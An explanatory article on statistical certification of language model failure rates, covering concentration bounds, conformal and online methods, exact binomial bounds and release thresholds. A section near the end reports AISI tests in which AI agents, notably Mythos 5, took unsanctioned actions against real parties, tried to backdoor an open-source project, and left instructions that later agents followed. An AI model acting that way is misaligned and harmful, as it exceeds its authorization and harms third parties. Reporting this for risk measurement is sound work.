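# What concentration, conformal and online methods guarantee when certifying the risks of language models

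## What a risk certificate for a language model claims

A risk certificate for a language model is a statistical statement about how often the model's outputs fail. A typical one reads "this model's failure rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence". The issuer might be a developer before a release, an auditor afterwards, or a hospital that wants to know what its clinicians will be reading. The issuer can examine perhaps a thousand outputs and wants to draw a conclusion from them about the far larger number that nobody will examine.

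Three families of statistical methods produce such statements: concentration bounds, conformal methods and online methods. Zhang and Kang's *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, a workshop paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), compares the three for language model agents, which act through tools as well as write text. The families guarantee different things, but this is easy to miss because researchers in this area use the word "coverage" for four different claims.

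### From a prompt to a loss

A language model receives a *prompt*, which is text from a user or program, and returns an *output*. It usually generates the output by sampling, which means that it repeatedly computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

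A *grader* assigns each output a *loss*, r, from 0 to 1. The grader can be program code (such as a test suite for generated software), a second model working from a rubric, or a human expert. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output, but it can also give partial credit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies models that extract names and data fields from documents, and uses a loss that falls as the extraction gets closer to the reference answer.

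A certificate depends on its grader's definition of failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution would have left the user better off. A certificate built on that grader would count the episode as a failure. The opposite error, in which the grader misses a harm, is more worrying. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) states that its guarantee holds relative to an automatic checker, and that harms outside the checker's scope need other safeguards.

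The *risk*, R, is the expected loss over a stated population of prompts and outputs:

R = E[r(X, Y)]

X is a prompt, Y is the output the system samples for it, and E is the average over both draws. With a loss of 0 or 1, R is the failure rate. R is specific to one population and one system, which includes the instructions and sampling settings as well as the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, constructs a case in which lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, so a certificate issued at one temperature does not apply at the other.

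### Why an observed failure rate is not a guarantee

Nobody observes R. What an evaluator can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on n graded examples:

R̂ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The running example is a company that wants to deploy a question-answering assistant. It draws 1,000 prompts independently from the population it cares about, samples one output for each, and grades every output. Of these, 20 fail. Each output also has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be acceptable. The company will accept a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate.

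The empirical risk is 2%. But an assistant whose true failure rate was 2.5% would still show 20 failures or fewer in about 18% of such tests by luck. So the company can't certify a risk of "at most 2%" without adding a margin, and most of the research in this field is on how small that margin can be.

Miller treats the test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized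 accuracy. Evaluators who ignore this mistake noise for real differences fairly often. For example, *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The noise comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of outputs. In a worked example by Miller, where answers are right or wrong and questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, output sampling accounts for two thirds of the variance. Asking each question several times reduces that part of the variance but not the part that comes from the choice of questions, so 100 prompts answered ten times each do not count as 1,000 independent examples.

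Every certificate involves two small numbers that are easy to confuse. The *target*, α, is the highest risk the user tolerates (or, for some methods, the highest rate of missed coverage). The *error probability*, δ, is the chance, over the draw of the data, that the certificate is false. A company that sets α = 3% and δ = 5% wants at most 3% of outputs to fail, and accepts a 5% chance of certifying this when it is false. The 5% describes the procedure, because once the data are in, R either lies below the bound or it doesn't. If many companies followed the same procedure, up to one in twenty of them would on average hold a false certificate.

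The *calibration set* is the set of n graded examples from which an evaluator computes a bound or a threshold. The examples have to be fresh, because if engineers used them to tune the assistant's instructions, the assistant will look better on them than it is.

### Independent and exchangeable examples

Every method needs an assumption that connects observed examples to unobserved ones. The stronger of the two standard assumptions is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*). Suppose the company keeps a log of ten prompts, two of which always make the assistant fail and eight of which never do. An evaluator picks one at random, grades the output, puts the prompt back and picks again. Each draw has a 2/10 probability of producing a failure, whatever the earlier draws produced.

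Now suppose the evaluator does not put the prompt back. After a failure, the chance that the next draw fails drops from 2/10 to 1/9, so the draws are no longer independent. But "fail, then pass" and "pass, then fail" each have probability 8/45. The draws are still *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives i.i.d. data and sampling without replacement as two standard cases of exchangeability. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than i.i.d.

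*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging two i.i.d. distributions also produces exchangeable data, and this case shows why the difference between exchangeability and independence matters for a certificate. If a provider flips a coin once and then serves everyone either a version of the model that never fails or one that fails 10% of the time, the risk before the flip is 5%. But even a large test will show a failure rate near 0% or near 10%, and an evaluator who tested the perfect version would certify a bound far below 5%. A concentration bound on the 5% risk fails here because it needs independence. A conformal prediction about the next output still holds, because that output comes from the same version as the calibration set. If the provider swaps versions between the test and deployment, neither guarantee holds.

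### Release thresholds, and certificates that say nothing

The company can fix a *release threshold*, λ, and release an output to users only if its confidence score is at least λ. Otherwise the system *abstains*, meaning it declines to answer or passes the prompt to a person.

When a system can abstain, its failures can be measured by two rates. The *released risk* is the failure rate among released outputs, and the *overall released-failure rate* divides released failures by all incoming prompts. If the system receives 100 prompts and releases 50 outputs, 5 of which are failures, the released risk is 10% and the overall rate is 5%. A user who reads only released answers faces the 10% rate. The overall rate can be low just because the system abstains often.

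A certificate is *valid* if it holds as often as promised whenever its assumptions hold. A valid certificate can still be *vacuous*, or uninformative, like "the failure rate is at most 1" or a set of candidate answers that contains every possible answer. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, therefore judge methods on efficiency as well as validity, meaning that prediction sets should be small, and smaller for easier cases. A bound is *tight* if it comes close to the smallest value that the assumptions allow. Some authors mean tightness only in the limit. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, call their method asymptotically tight because the risk approaches the target from below as the calibration set grows, but for small calibration sets the method returns an uninformative set.

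### Four claims under the word "coverage"

When a paper reports 95% coverage, it helps to ask what would change if someone repeated the whole exercise, and what would stay put.

The claim closest to everyday usage is that the mean risk R of a fixed system lies below a bound. R is unknown but fixed, because the system and the population are fixed. The bound is random because it depends on the test sample, and another thousand prompts could have produced a different number of failures. Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the bound is at or above R, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1−δ. This is called a *high-probability guarantee* because the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. The bound describes an average over outputs and does not identify which ones will fail.

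Conformal prediction usually gives a guarantee about the next case. In an example from Campos and colleagues, a classifier for medical reports returns a set of possible diseases that contains the right one with probability at least 1−α. This probability is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the next report, with the model, the scoring rule and α fixed. Statisticians call this a *marginal guarantee*. For the particular calibration set that an evaluator drew, the error rate may be higher than α. With 500 calibration examples and α = 10%, Hultberg and colleagues give a 48% chance of drawing a set for which the true rate of missed answers exceeds 10%.

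Zhang and Kang apply the same idea to the next output's loss. In the running example, 980 of the 1,000 losses are 0, so at α = 5% the conformal bound on the next loss is 0. The method guarantees only that the next loss will stay at or below the reported level with probability at least 95%, which is compatible with a failure rate of 2% or 4%. A reader who mistook the 0 for a bound on R would wrongly conclude that the assistant never fails.

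A different claim concerns a threshold λ that the evaluator chose from the data. The model, the confidence score, the population and α are fixed, but the calibration set is random, and so is λ, because the evaluator computed it from that set. Kotte asks for a λ whose released risk is at most α, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. An evaluator who tries two hundred thresholds and keeps the one that looks best cannot use an ordinary bound for it, because the search favours thresholds whose risk looks low by chance.

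Papers use the name "conformal risk control" for different guarantees. Kotte uses it for his high-probability procedure, and Khosravi and Huo also list conformal risk control among the high-probability methods. Campos and colleagues describe it as a bound on the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, and Hultberg and colleagues also class it as marginal. The marginal reading fits the original method. A buyer who sees the name on a certificate can check whether it states a δ. If it doesn't, the guarantee is probably marginal.

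Finally, some methods offer a *long-run average guarantee*, which promises that the error frequency over a stream of outputs stays near α. The method fixes α and a rule for adjusting the threshold after each graded output. The guarantee follows from the rule by algebra, so it holds for any sequence of outputs, random or not (in Kotte's version, as long as the threshold does not reach the end of its range). It survives changes in the model and its users that would invalidate the other three claims, but it is weak at any given moment, since a hundred failures in a row followed by 1,900 good outputs average out to 5%. Kotte's version also counts each abstention as a loss of zero, so it keeps the overall released-failure rate near α, not the released risk.

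### The three families

Concentration bounds limit how far the average of many independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. An evaluator uses the observed losses and δ to compute an upper bound on R. Some versions assume only that losses lie between 0 and 1, while others also use the observed variance, which helps when failures are rare. Zhang and Kang recommend concentration bounds for offline evaluation, where an evaluator can collect independent prompts and outputs in a batch. The company with 20 failures in 1,000 can use them to bound its model's failure rate directly and, with more care, to certify a release threshold.

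Conformal methods work with ranks. If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to land at any position when all of them are sorted by score, so a suitably high-ranked calibration score bounds the next one with a known probability. This requires no assumptions about the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor model still produces valid prediction sets, but they will be large and potentially infinite. Conformal risk control extends the approach beyond whether the set contains the answer to other losses that cannot rise as the set grows.

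Online methods process outputs as they arrive and can give two different guarantees. Adaptive conformal methods guarantee a long-run average. Other methods give an *anytime-valid* guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ the bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the user can check the results and stop at any point. Khosravi and Huo motivate this guarantee with a hospital whose contract caps flagged answers at 5% of all released answers, evaluated continuously on the hospital's own stream. A long-run average is not enough here, because an early cluster of failures could breach the contract even if the average later fell below the cap. In the anytime-valid claim, the whole data stream is random, while α, δ and the testing rule are fixed in advance.

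Zhang and Kang's own online method gives neither guarantee in full. It smooths a quantile of recent losses over a sliding window, and they describe its bounds as approximate. A single paper can also contain more than one kind of guarantee. *C-SafeGen*, on filtering unsafe claims out of generated text, derives a high-probability upper bound on the method's risk, but it proves only asymptotic control for prompts that arrive in sequence. A hospital with the contract above could not rely on the asymptotic result for its first thousand answers.

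## Bounding the failure rate of a fixed system from a test sample

The company in the running example freezes its assistant and its grader before the test, and the 1,000 prompts are fresh. The losses r₁, …, rₙ are then i.i.d. with mean R, and the company needs to use them to compute an upper bound U on R that holds with probability at least 1−δ.

With 20 failures in 1,000 and δ = 5%, three standard methods give upper bounds U of 5.9%, 4.1% and 2.9%. All three are valid, but only 2.9% supports the company's claim that at most 3% of outputs fail. The company must choose its method before it sees the losses, because the smallest of several valid bounds is not generally valid at the same δ.

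### Hoeffding's bound

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known of these bounds in 1963. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it in the one-sided form that a certificate needs. With probability at least 1−δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The bound requires only that the losses be i.i.d. and lie between 0 and 1, so it covers partial-credit losses as well as pass/fail ones.

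The proof is short, and it shows where the bound loses precision. Suppose the margin added to R̂ is t. The bound fails if R̂ lands more than t below R. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches c with probability at most its mean divided by c) gives

P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[ e^(sn(R − R̂)) ]

Because the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n identical factors, E[e^(s(R − r))]. The logarithm of each factor, as a function of s, has value and slope zero at s = 0. Its second derivative at every s is the variance of some quantity confined to an interval of length 1, which is at most 1/4, so the logarithm is at most s²/8 and each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in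 the formula.

For the company, the margin is √(2.996/2000), or 3.9 percentage points, so U = 5.9%. The margin would have been the same if the assistant had failed 500 times, because the proof allows for a variance of 1/4, which is the variance of a system that fails half the time. The assistant's losses have a variance of about 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, less than a twelfth of that. Hoeffding's bound is therefore loosest for reliable systems, which are the ones people want to certify. Halving the margin also takes four times as many prompts.

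Maurer and Pontil mention that Hoeffding's own paper contains a stronger form. It comes from the same proof without the step that replaces the variance by 1/4. Among all losses between 0 and 1 with mean R, the pass/fail loss has the largest exponential moment, and this moment has a simple formula. Keeping it exact gives a bound that is often called the Chernoff bound: U is the largest R that satisfies

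R̂ ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

A computer has to solve this numerically, but the assumptions are the same as before, and the company's bound drops from 5.9% to 3.3%.

### Using the observed variance

If someone told the company the true variance V of its losses, it could use Bennett's inequality, in which the margin is √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n). With V = 0.0196, U would be 3.2%. But V is as unknown as R. Maurer and Pontil's *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the sample variance V̂ instead. With probability at least 1−δ,

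R ≤ R̂ + √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Not knowing V makes the margin larger. The proof assigns half of δ to Bennett's inequality and the other half to the chance that the sample standard deviation is too low, which is why ln(2/δ) appears. Correcting for a low sample standard deviation adds about 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin. The coefficient 7/3 is the sum of this 2 and the 1/3 already in Bennett's inequality.

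For the company, the variance term is 1.2 points and the additive term is 0.9 points, so U = 4.1%. The additive term shrinks like 1/n and the variance term like 1/√n, so with enough data the variance term makes up nearly all of the margin. If the variance is zero, however, the whole margin shrinks like 1/n.

On small samples, the additive term can make the empirical Bernstein bound looser than Hoeffding's. Kotte shows that empirical Bernstein is tighter exactly when the sample variance is below a cut-off that depends on n and δ and approaches 1/4 as n grows. With δ = 10% and fewer than 35 examples, no variance is low enough. For 1,000 pass/fail results and the one-sided bounds used here, empirical Bernstein is tighter when the observed failure rate is below about 14%.

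Partial-credit losses can have far lower variance than a pass/fail loss with the same mean, but this gives empirical Bernstein an advantage over the Chernoff form only once there are thousands of examples. Kotte's data include a document-extraction task with 600 documents, where the mean loss was 0.033 and the variance 0.007 (averaged over five models). For a single model with those figures, the empirical Bernstein bound at δ = 5% would be 5.7%, well below Hoeffding's 8.3% but slightly above the 5.4% from the Chernoff form. More than half of empirical Bernstein's margin above the mean loss comes from its additive term. With 6,000 documents, empirical Bernstein would give 3.7% and the Chernoff form 3.9%.

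Maurer and Pontil also prove their bound for losses that are independent but not identically distributed. This is useful for a company that samples a fixed number of prompts from each product line. If it samples 500 from each of two lines, the bound applies to the average of the two lines' risks.

### The exact binomial bound

When every loss is 0 or 1, the evaluator knows more than the variance. The number of failures has a binomial distribution, and R is its only unknown. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934 to construct a bound with no inequality in it. If the test produced k failures, U is the value of p that solves

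Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is p, and it falls as p rises. U is therefore the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance. If R is above U, the failure count fell in the lowest 5% of its distribution, which happens at most 5% of the time. Software can compute U as the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k.

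For 20 failures in 1,000, U = 2.9%, and the company can issue its certificate. One more failure would have raised U to 3.01%, too high to certify. The certificate also depends on using a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval, which many papers report, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper end here is 3.1%. A company that cares only about the upper end can use all of δ there, as long as it decides this before the test.

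A simpler and more common calculation treats R̂ as normally distributed, as the central limit theorem (CLT) suggests, and would give the company a bound of 2.7%. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this on samples smaller than a few hundred. In one of its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For rare failures, the method is unreliable even with 1,000 prompts. An assistant whose true failure rate was 2.73% would produce 20 failures or fewer in about 9% of tests, and in all of them the normal calculation would put the bound below the true rate. If a test finds no failures, the calculation gives a bound of 0.

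The same paper also finds that Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value more often than their stated confidence level, which makes them wider than necessary, and it recommends Wilson intervals (a better approximation) or Bayesian ones. This seems right for error bars on a leaderboard, where being correct on average is good enough. But the alternatives are unsuitable for a certificate, because its issuer promises an error probability of at most δ whatever the system's R is, and only Clopper–Pearson guarantees this. Its extra width arises mostly because the number of failures must be a whole number.

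### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

Suppose the company tests n prompts and sees no failure. The binomial equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the rule of thumb that n trials without a failure support a bound of 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand such trials certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Certifying a rate of one failure in 10,000 takes 29,956 such trials, and one in a million takes about three million.

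The methods differ far more here than they did with 20 failures. The table gives one-sided bounds at δ = 5%.

| Method | Losses | 20 failures in 1,000 | 0 failures in 1,000 | Clean trials to certify 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | any in [0, 1] | 5.9% | 3.9% | about 150 million |
| Chernoff form | any in [0, 1] | 3.3% | 0.30% | about 30,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | any in [0, 1] | 4.1% | 0.86% | about 86,000 |
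| Clopper–Pearson | 0 or 1 only | 2.9% | 0.30% | about 30,000 |

Hoeffding's bound requires 150 million test cases because its margin shrinks only as 1/√n. Reducing that margin to 0.0001 takes n of order 100 million, however rarely the system fails. An evaluator who used the bound on a test with no failures would waste nearly all of the evidence.

No method that uses only pass/fail results and assumes only independence can certify the same bound with fewer than 30,000 trials. Suppose a method certifies a failure rate of at most α after n trials without a failure. If the system's true rate is slightly above α, it passes all n trials with probability about (1 − α)^n, and the certificate is then false. The method is therefore valid only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which requires n to be at least about ln(1/δ)/α. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound attains this minimum because it solves (1 − α)^n = δ.

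When some failures are expected, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test for telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one is a cut-off on the number of failures. Certifying with Clopper–Pearson applies such a cut-off, though a rule that flips a coin in borderline cases can do slightly better. If the company's true failure rate is 2%, a Clopper–Pearson test with 1,000 prompts has a 56% chance of certifying a rate of at most 3%. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 1,600 prompts with Clopper–Pearson, 4,200 with empirical Bernstein and 18,000 with Hoeffding.

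This chance of passing deserves as much attention in planning as δ does. A test of 29,956 trials that allows no failures will pass a system that fails once in 20,000 trials only 22% of the time, even though its failure rate is half the allowed rate. A system that fails once in 100,000 passes 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to about 47,400, but the system that fails once in 100,000 then passes 92% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the plan in advance, because extending the test after a failure breaks the guarantee unless the method allows for repeated looks at the data.

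### How researchers have certified language models

The statistics in recent certification papers are mostly Clopper–Pearson. What differs is the population from which the trials come.

The narrowest population is a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one harmful request and bound the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. Only the sampling of the output is random, so the trials are i.i.d. by construction. In several experiments the grader was a list of forbidden words. Plain sampling found no harmful output in any tabulated configuration, so the two-sided 95% intervals all start at 0, and their upper ends range from 3.8% to 28.4%.

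Those upper ends are high because each method had only 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) per configuration. Solving the zero-failure formula for the sample size gives about 11 complete responses for an upper end of 28.4%, and about 95 for 3.8%. The lower end is a harder problem, because an evaluator needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at a rate of p.

Nazeri and colleagues get around this by using the probability that the model assigns to each fragment of text, which a pass/fail record leaves out. From these probabilities they can calculate the exact probability of any output. Their algorithm searches for harmful outputs and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty, given the grader's judgments, and needs no δ. In one experiment the bound reached 1.3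 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million responses to detect a rate that low. The upper end of the sampling interval in that configuration was 10%, so the true rate could lie anywhere from roughly one in a million to one in ten. The method shows that the model is not perfectly safe on that prompt, but it does not lower the upper bound, which a safety certificate needs.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify over conversations instead. They build 68 scenarios from a public collection of harmful requests, 28 on chemical and biological topics and 40 on cybercrime. For each scenario they define four probability distributions over sequences of user queries. They sample 50 conversations from each distribution, have GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic, and compute a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability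 of a conversation with a catastrophic reply. In the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 under the least favourable distribution ran from 72.1% to 93.5%. The median interval for Amazon's Nova Premier ran from 0 to 7.1% under two of the distributions.

The 7.1% is what the formula gives for 0 failures in 50 conversations, so no model could have done better in this design, however safe it was. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. A one-sided bound of 1% would take 299 conversations without a failure per distribution. The median of many intervals is a reasonable summary, but it isn't a 95% interval for any quantity. Each model has 272 intervals (68 scenarios times four distributions), each with a 5% error probability, so on average up to 14 of them may miss the true value.

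Treating a whole conversation as one trial is a good choice because the binomial calculation then requires independence only between conversations, even if the replies within each one depend heavily on each other. The alternative is to bound the probability that each turn is safe and multiply these bounds. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, show that the resulting guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. If each turn is safe with probability at least 95%, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe is about 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty. They get a stronger bound by adding assumptions about how conversations evolve. They also aim to bound the worst case over every attacker who makes small text edits, which is more ambitious than Wang and colleagues' bound on an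 average over a declared distribution.

In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) apply the whole-trial approach to agents that pick software tools from a registry to which outsiders can add entries. Each trial is a user request followed by ten rounds, in which another language model adds misleading tools based on the agent's last choice. The trial counts as a success only if the agent picks an acceptable tool in all ten rounds. Every trial starts from scratch, so the 1,000 trials are i.i.d. despite the adaptation within each one. For two kinds of misleading tools, the one-sided 95% upper bound was about 20%.

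This 20% is an upper bound on the success rate, so it certifies that the agent fails at least about 80% of the time. A reader who skims the paper could mistake a "certified upper bound" for good news. Both this certificate and that of Wang and colleagues hold for a distribution that the researchers specified themselves. This makes the i.i.d. assumption true by design, which is rare and valuable, but no calculation on the 1,000 trials can show whether real tool publishers or attackers behave like the generator.

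### Ten runs out of 122

Most published test results come without a declared distribution, so it takes care to tell whether a bound on them is meaningful. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported running a cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations.

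Failures have to be counted by run rather than by action. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned against reading the 19 actions as independent breaches, because they were concentrated in a few related chains of behaviour. For 10 failed runs out of 122, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 13.5%.

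It is hard to say what population this number describes. The runs covered seven models, which were not a random sample of any larger group. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives a separate count for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves 1 failure in 79 runs for the other models combined. The observed rates are 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the others, with upper bounds of 34% and 6%. The pooled 8% mostly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model.

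Even the bound for Mythos 5 alone is doubtful, because the binomial formula assumes that runs are independent. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent left public messages and instructions that other agents could use, and that later agents found and followed them. One run could therefore make unsanctioned action more likely in the next. To get a bound with a clear meaning, an evaluator would have to test one model in one configuration, isolate the runs from each other, and fix their number in advance.

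The population would still need a precise description. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a later analysis in which Anthropic restarted the agent from one point in a recorded transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 21% is a rate over whole runs of the challenge, while the 83% is a rate over continuations from a single moment in one run, so the two figures are consistent.

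## Choosing a release threshold, and when no threshold can meet the target

The company's 3% certificate covers an assistant that answers every prompt. Suppose a customer now asks for a stricter promise that at most 1% of the answers its staff read will fail. The assistant fails on about 2% of prompts, so the company must withhold some answers. It needs a release threshold λ and a certificate for the released risk at that threshold.

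To meet some targets, a system must withhold a large share of its answers, whatever threshold it uses. The company can calculate the minimum share with one line of arithmetic before calibrating.

### The abstention floor

Let μ be the risk when the system answers everything, M the largest loss an output can have, and p the share of prompts whose outputs the system releases. Every output contributes to μ, whether the system releases it or not. If the released risk is at most α, the released outputs contribute at most αp. The withheld outputs contribute at most M(1 − p), since none of them has a loss above M. Therefore

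μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging gives the smallest possible abstention rate:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

Kotte calls this the abstention floor. It holds for any confidence score, statistical bound or calibration set size, so improving any of them cannot take a system below it.

In one of his cases, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news articles with μ = 0.24. For α = 0.10 and M = 1, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. If each output either passes or fails, μ = 0.24 corresponds to 216 failures in 900 outputs. The best possible rule withholds only failures, and it must withhold 140 of them (15.6% of all outputs) to bring the failure rate among released outputs down to 10% (76 of 760). A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family has μ = 0.42 on this task and a floor of 35.6%.

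Kotte warns against an alternative formula, 1 − α/μ, which would give 58% here. In 156 of the 159 cases he checked, a rule that knew the losses could meet the target with less abstention than this formula gives. The 58% is instead the share of outputs a system would have to withhold at random to bring its *overall released-failure rate* down to 10%, and its released risk would still be 24%.

When M is below 1, the floor rises, because each withheld output removes less risk. If no loss could exceed 0.5, the floor in the same case would be 35%. Kotte suggests estimating M from held-out data, but the largest observed loss may be smaller than M, which would overstate the floor. Using M = 1 never overstates it, and makes no difference in his data, because complete misses occur in every task except one that was easy anyway.

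The evaluator also has to estimate μ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 10%, Kotte's correction for the estimation error is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed value of 0.24 would support a floor of only 11.3%.

For the company, μ is about 0.02 and α is 0.01, so the floor is 1.0%. Its target looks reachable.

### How weak scores push abstention above the floor

Only a system that withholds the worst outputs first can reach the floor. Kotte splits the excess above the floor into two gaps, one of which comes from how the losses are distributed. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.25, the floor is one third, but even a perfect ranking has to withhold the worse half of the outputs to bring the average loss of the rest down to 0.25. For pass/fail losses, this gap is zero.

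The other gap, usually the larger one, comes from the confidence score. A common measure of a score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. On the news articles, the best score Kotte tested was *self-consistency*, the share of ten sampled outputs that agree with the main answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.71 across models, compared with 0.54 for scores based on the model's token probabilities.

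To see how much abstention these figures imply, suppose the scores of good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, a score with an AUROC of 0.82 requires a little under 40% abstention. At 0.71 the system has to withhold about 70% of its outputs, and at 0.54 nearly all of them. The 72-billion-parameter model had only token-probability scores and received no certificate at α = 0.10, although its abstention floor was just 15.6%.

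If the score carries no information about failures, every threshold leaves the released risk at μ, and the only valid policy is to release nothing. Kotte combined several scores with a logistic regression fitted on separate data. This raised the AUROC by 0.004 on average, and whenever the combined score certified a case, at least one of the individual scores did too.

### Searching for a threshold uses up evidence

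If the threshold is fixed in advance, the released calibration examples are an i.i.d. sample of the outputs the system would release, so the bounds for a fixed system still apply, with n replaced by the number of released examples. Those bounds may not hold if the company compares many thresholds on the same calibration examples and keeps the one with the best result.

Suppose 15 candidate settings all have a risk slightly above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the 15 results were independent, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. An evaluator who reported that setting with its original bound would claim a 5% error probability when the actual probability was 54%. Neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same examples, so their errors tend to coincide and the probability is lower than 54%, but it is not guaranteed to be 5% or less.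 Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe the same problem for any setting that engineers tune after training.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and certify it on another. The search then requires no correction to δ, but it leaves fewer examples for certification. More data-efficient methods use the same examples for both steps and account for the search.

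### Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to two papers from 2021. Bates and colleagues introduced *risk-controlling prediction sets*, which calibrate a single threshold for a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and others then introduced *Learn then Test*, which removes that condition.

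To choose a release threshold with the method of Bates and colleagues, the evaluator starts at the strictest λ and lowers it step by step. At each step, the evaluator computes an upper bound U(λ) on the risk that is valid for that λ alone, with error probability δ. The evaluator stops as soon as U(λ) exceeds α and keeps the previous λ.

This search needs no correction for the number of thresholds. It can end at an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true risk exceeds α, only if it gets past the first unsafe threshold on the way down. That requires the bound at that one threshold to lie below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

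With a continuous range of thresholds, the argument works only if the risk never decreases as λ decreases. The overall released-failure rate meets this condition, because loosening the threshold can only add released failures. But the released risk can decrease as the threshold loosens. If the ten most confident answers include two failures and the hundred most confident include five, releasing the hundred instead of the ten lowers the released risk from 20% to 5%. Overconfident language models can easily produce this pattern.

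Learn then Test handles this case by treating the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. The evaluator lists a finite number of settings before looking at the losses. For each setting, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and rejects it if the bound U(λ) is at most α. The tests are designed so that the probability of even one false rejection is at most δ. All the settings that pass are certified together, so the user may pick any of them for any reason, such as the highest release rate. Farzaneh and Simeone note that the certified group can miss some safe settings.

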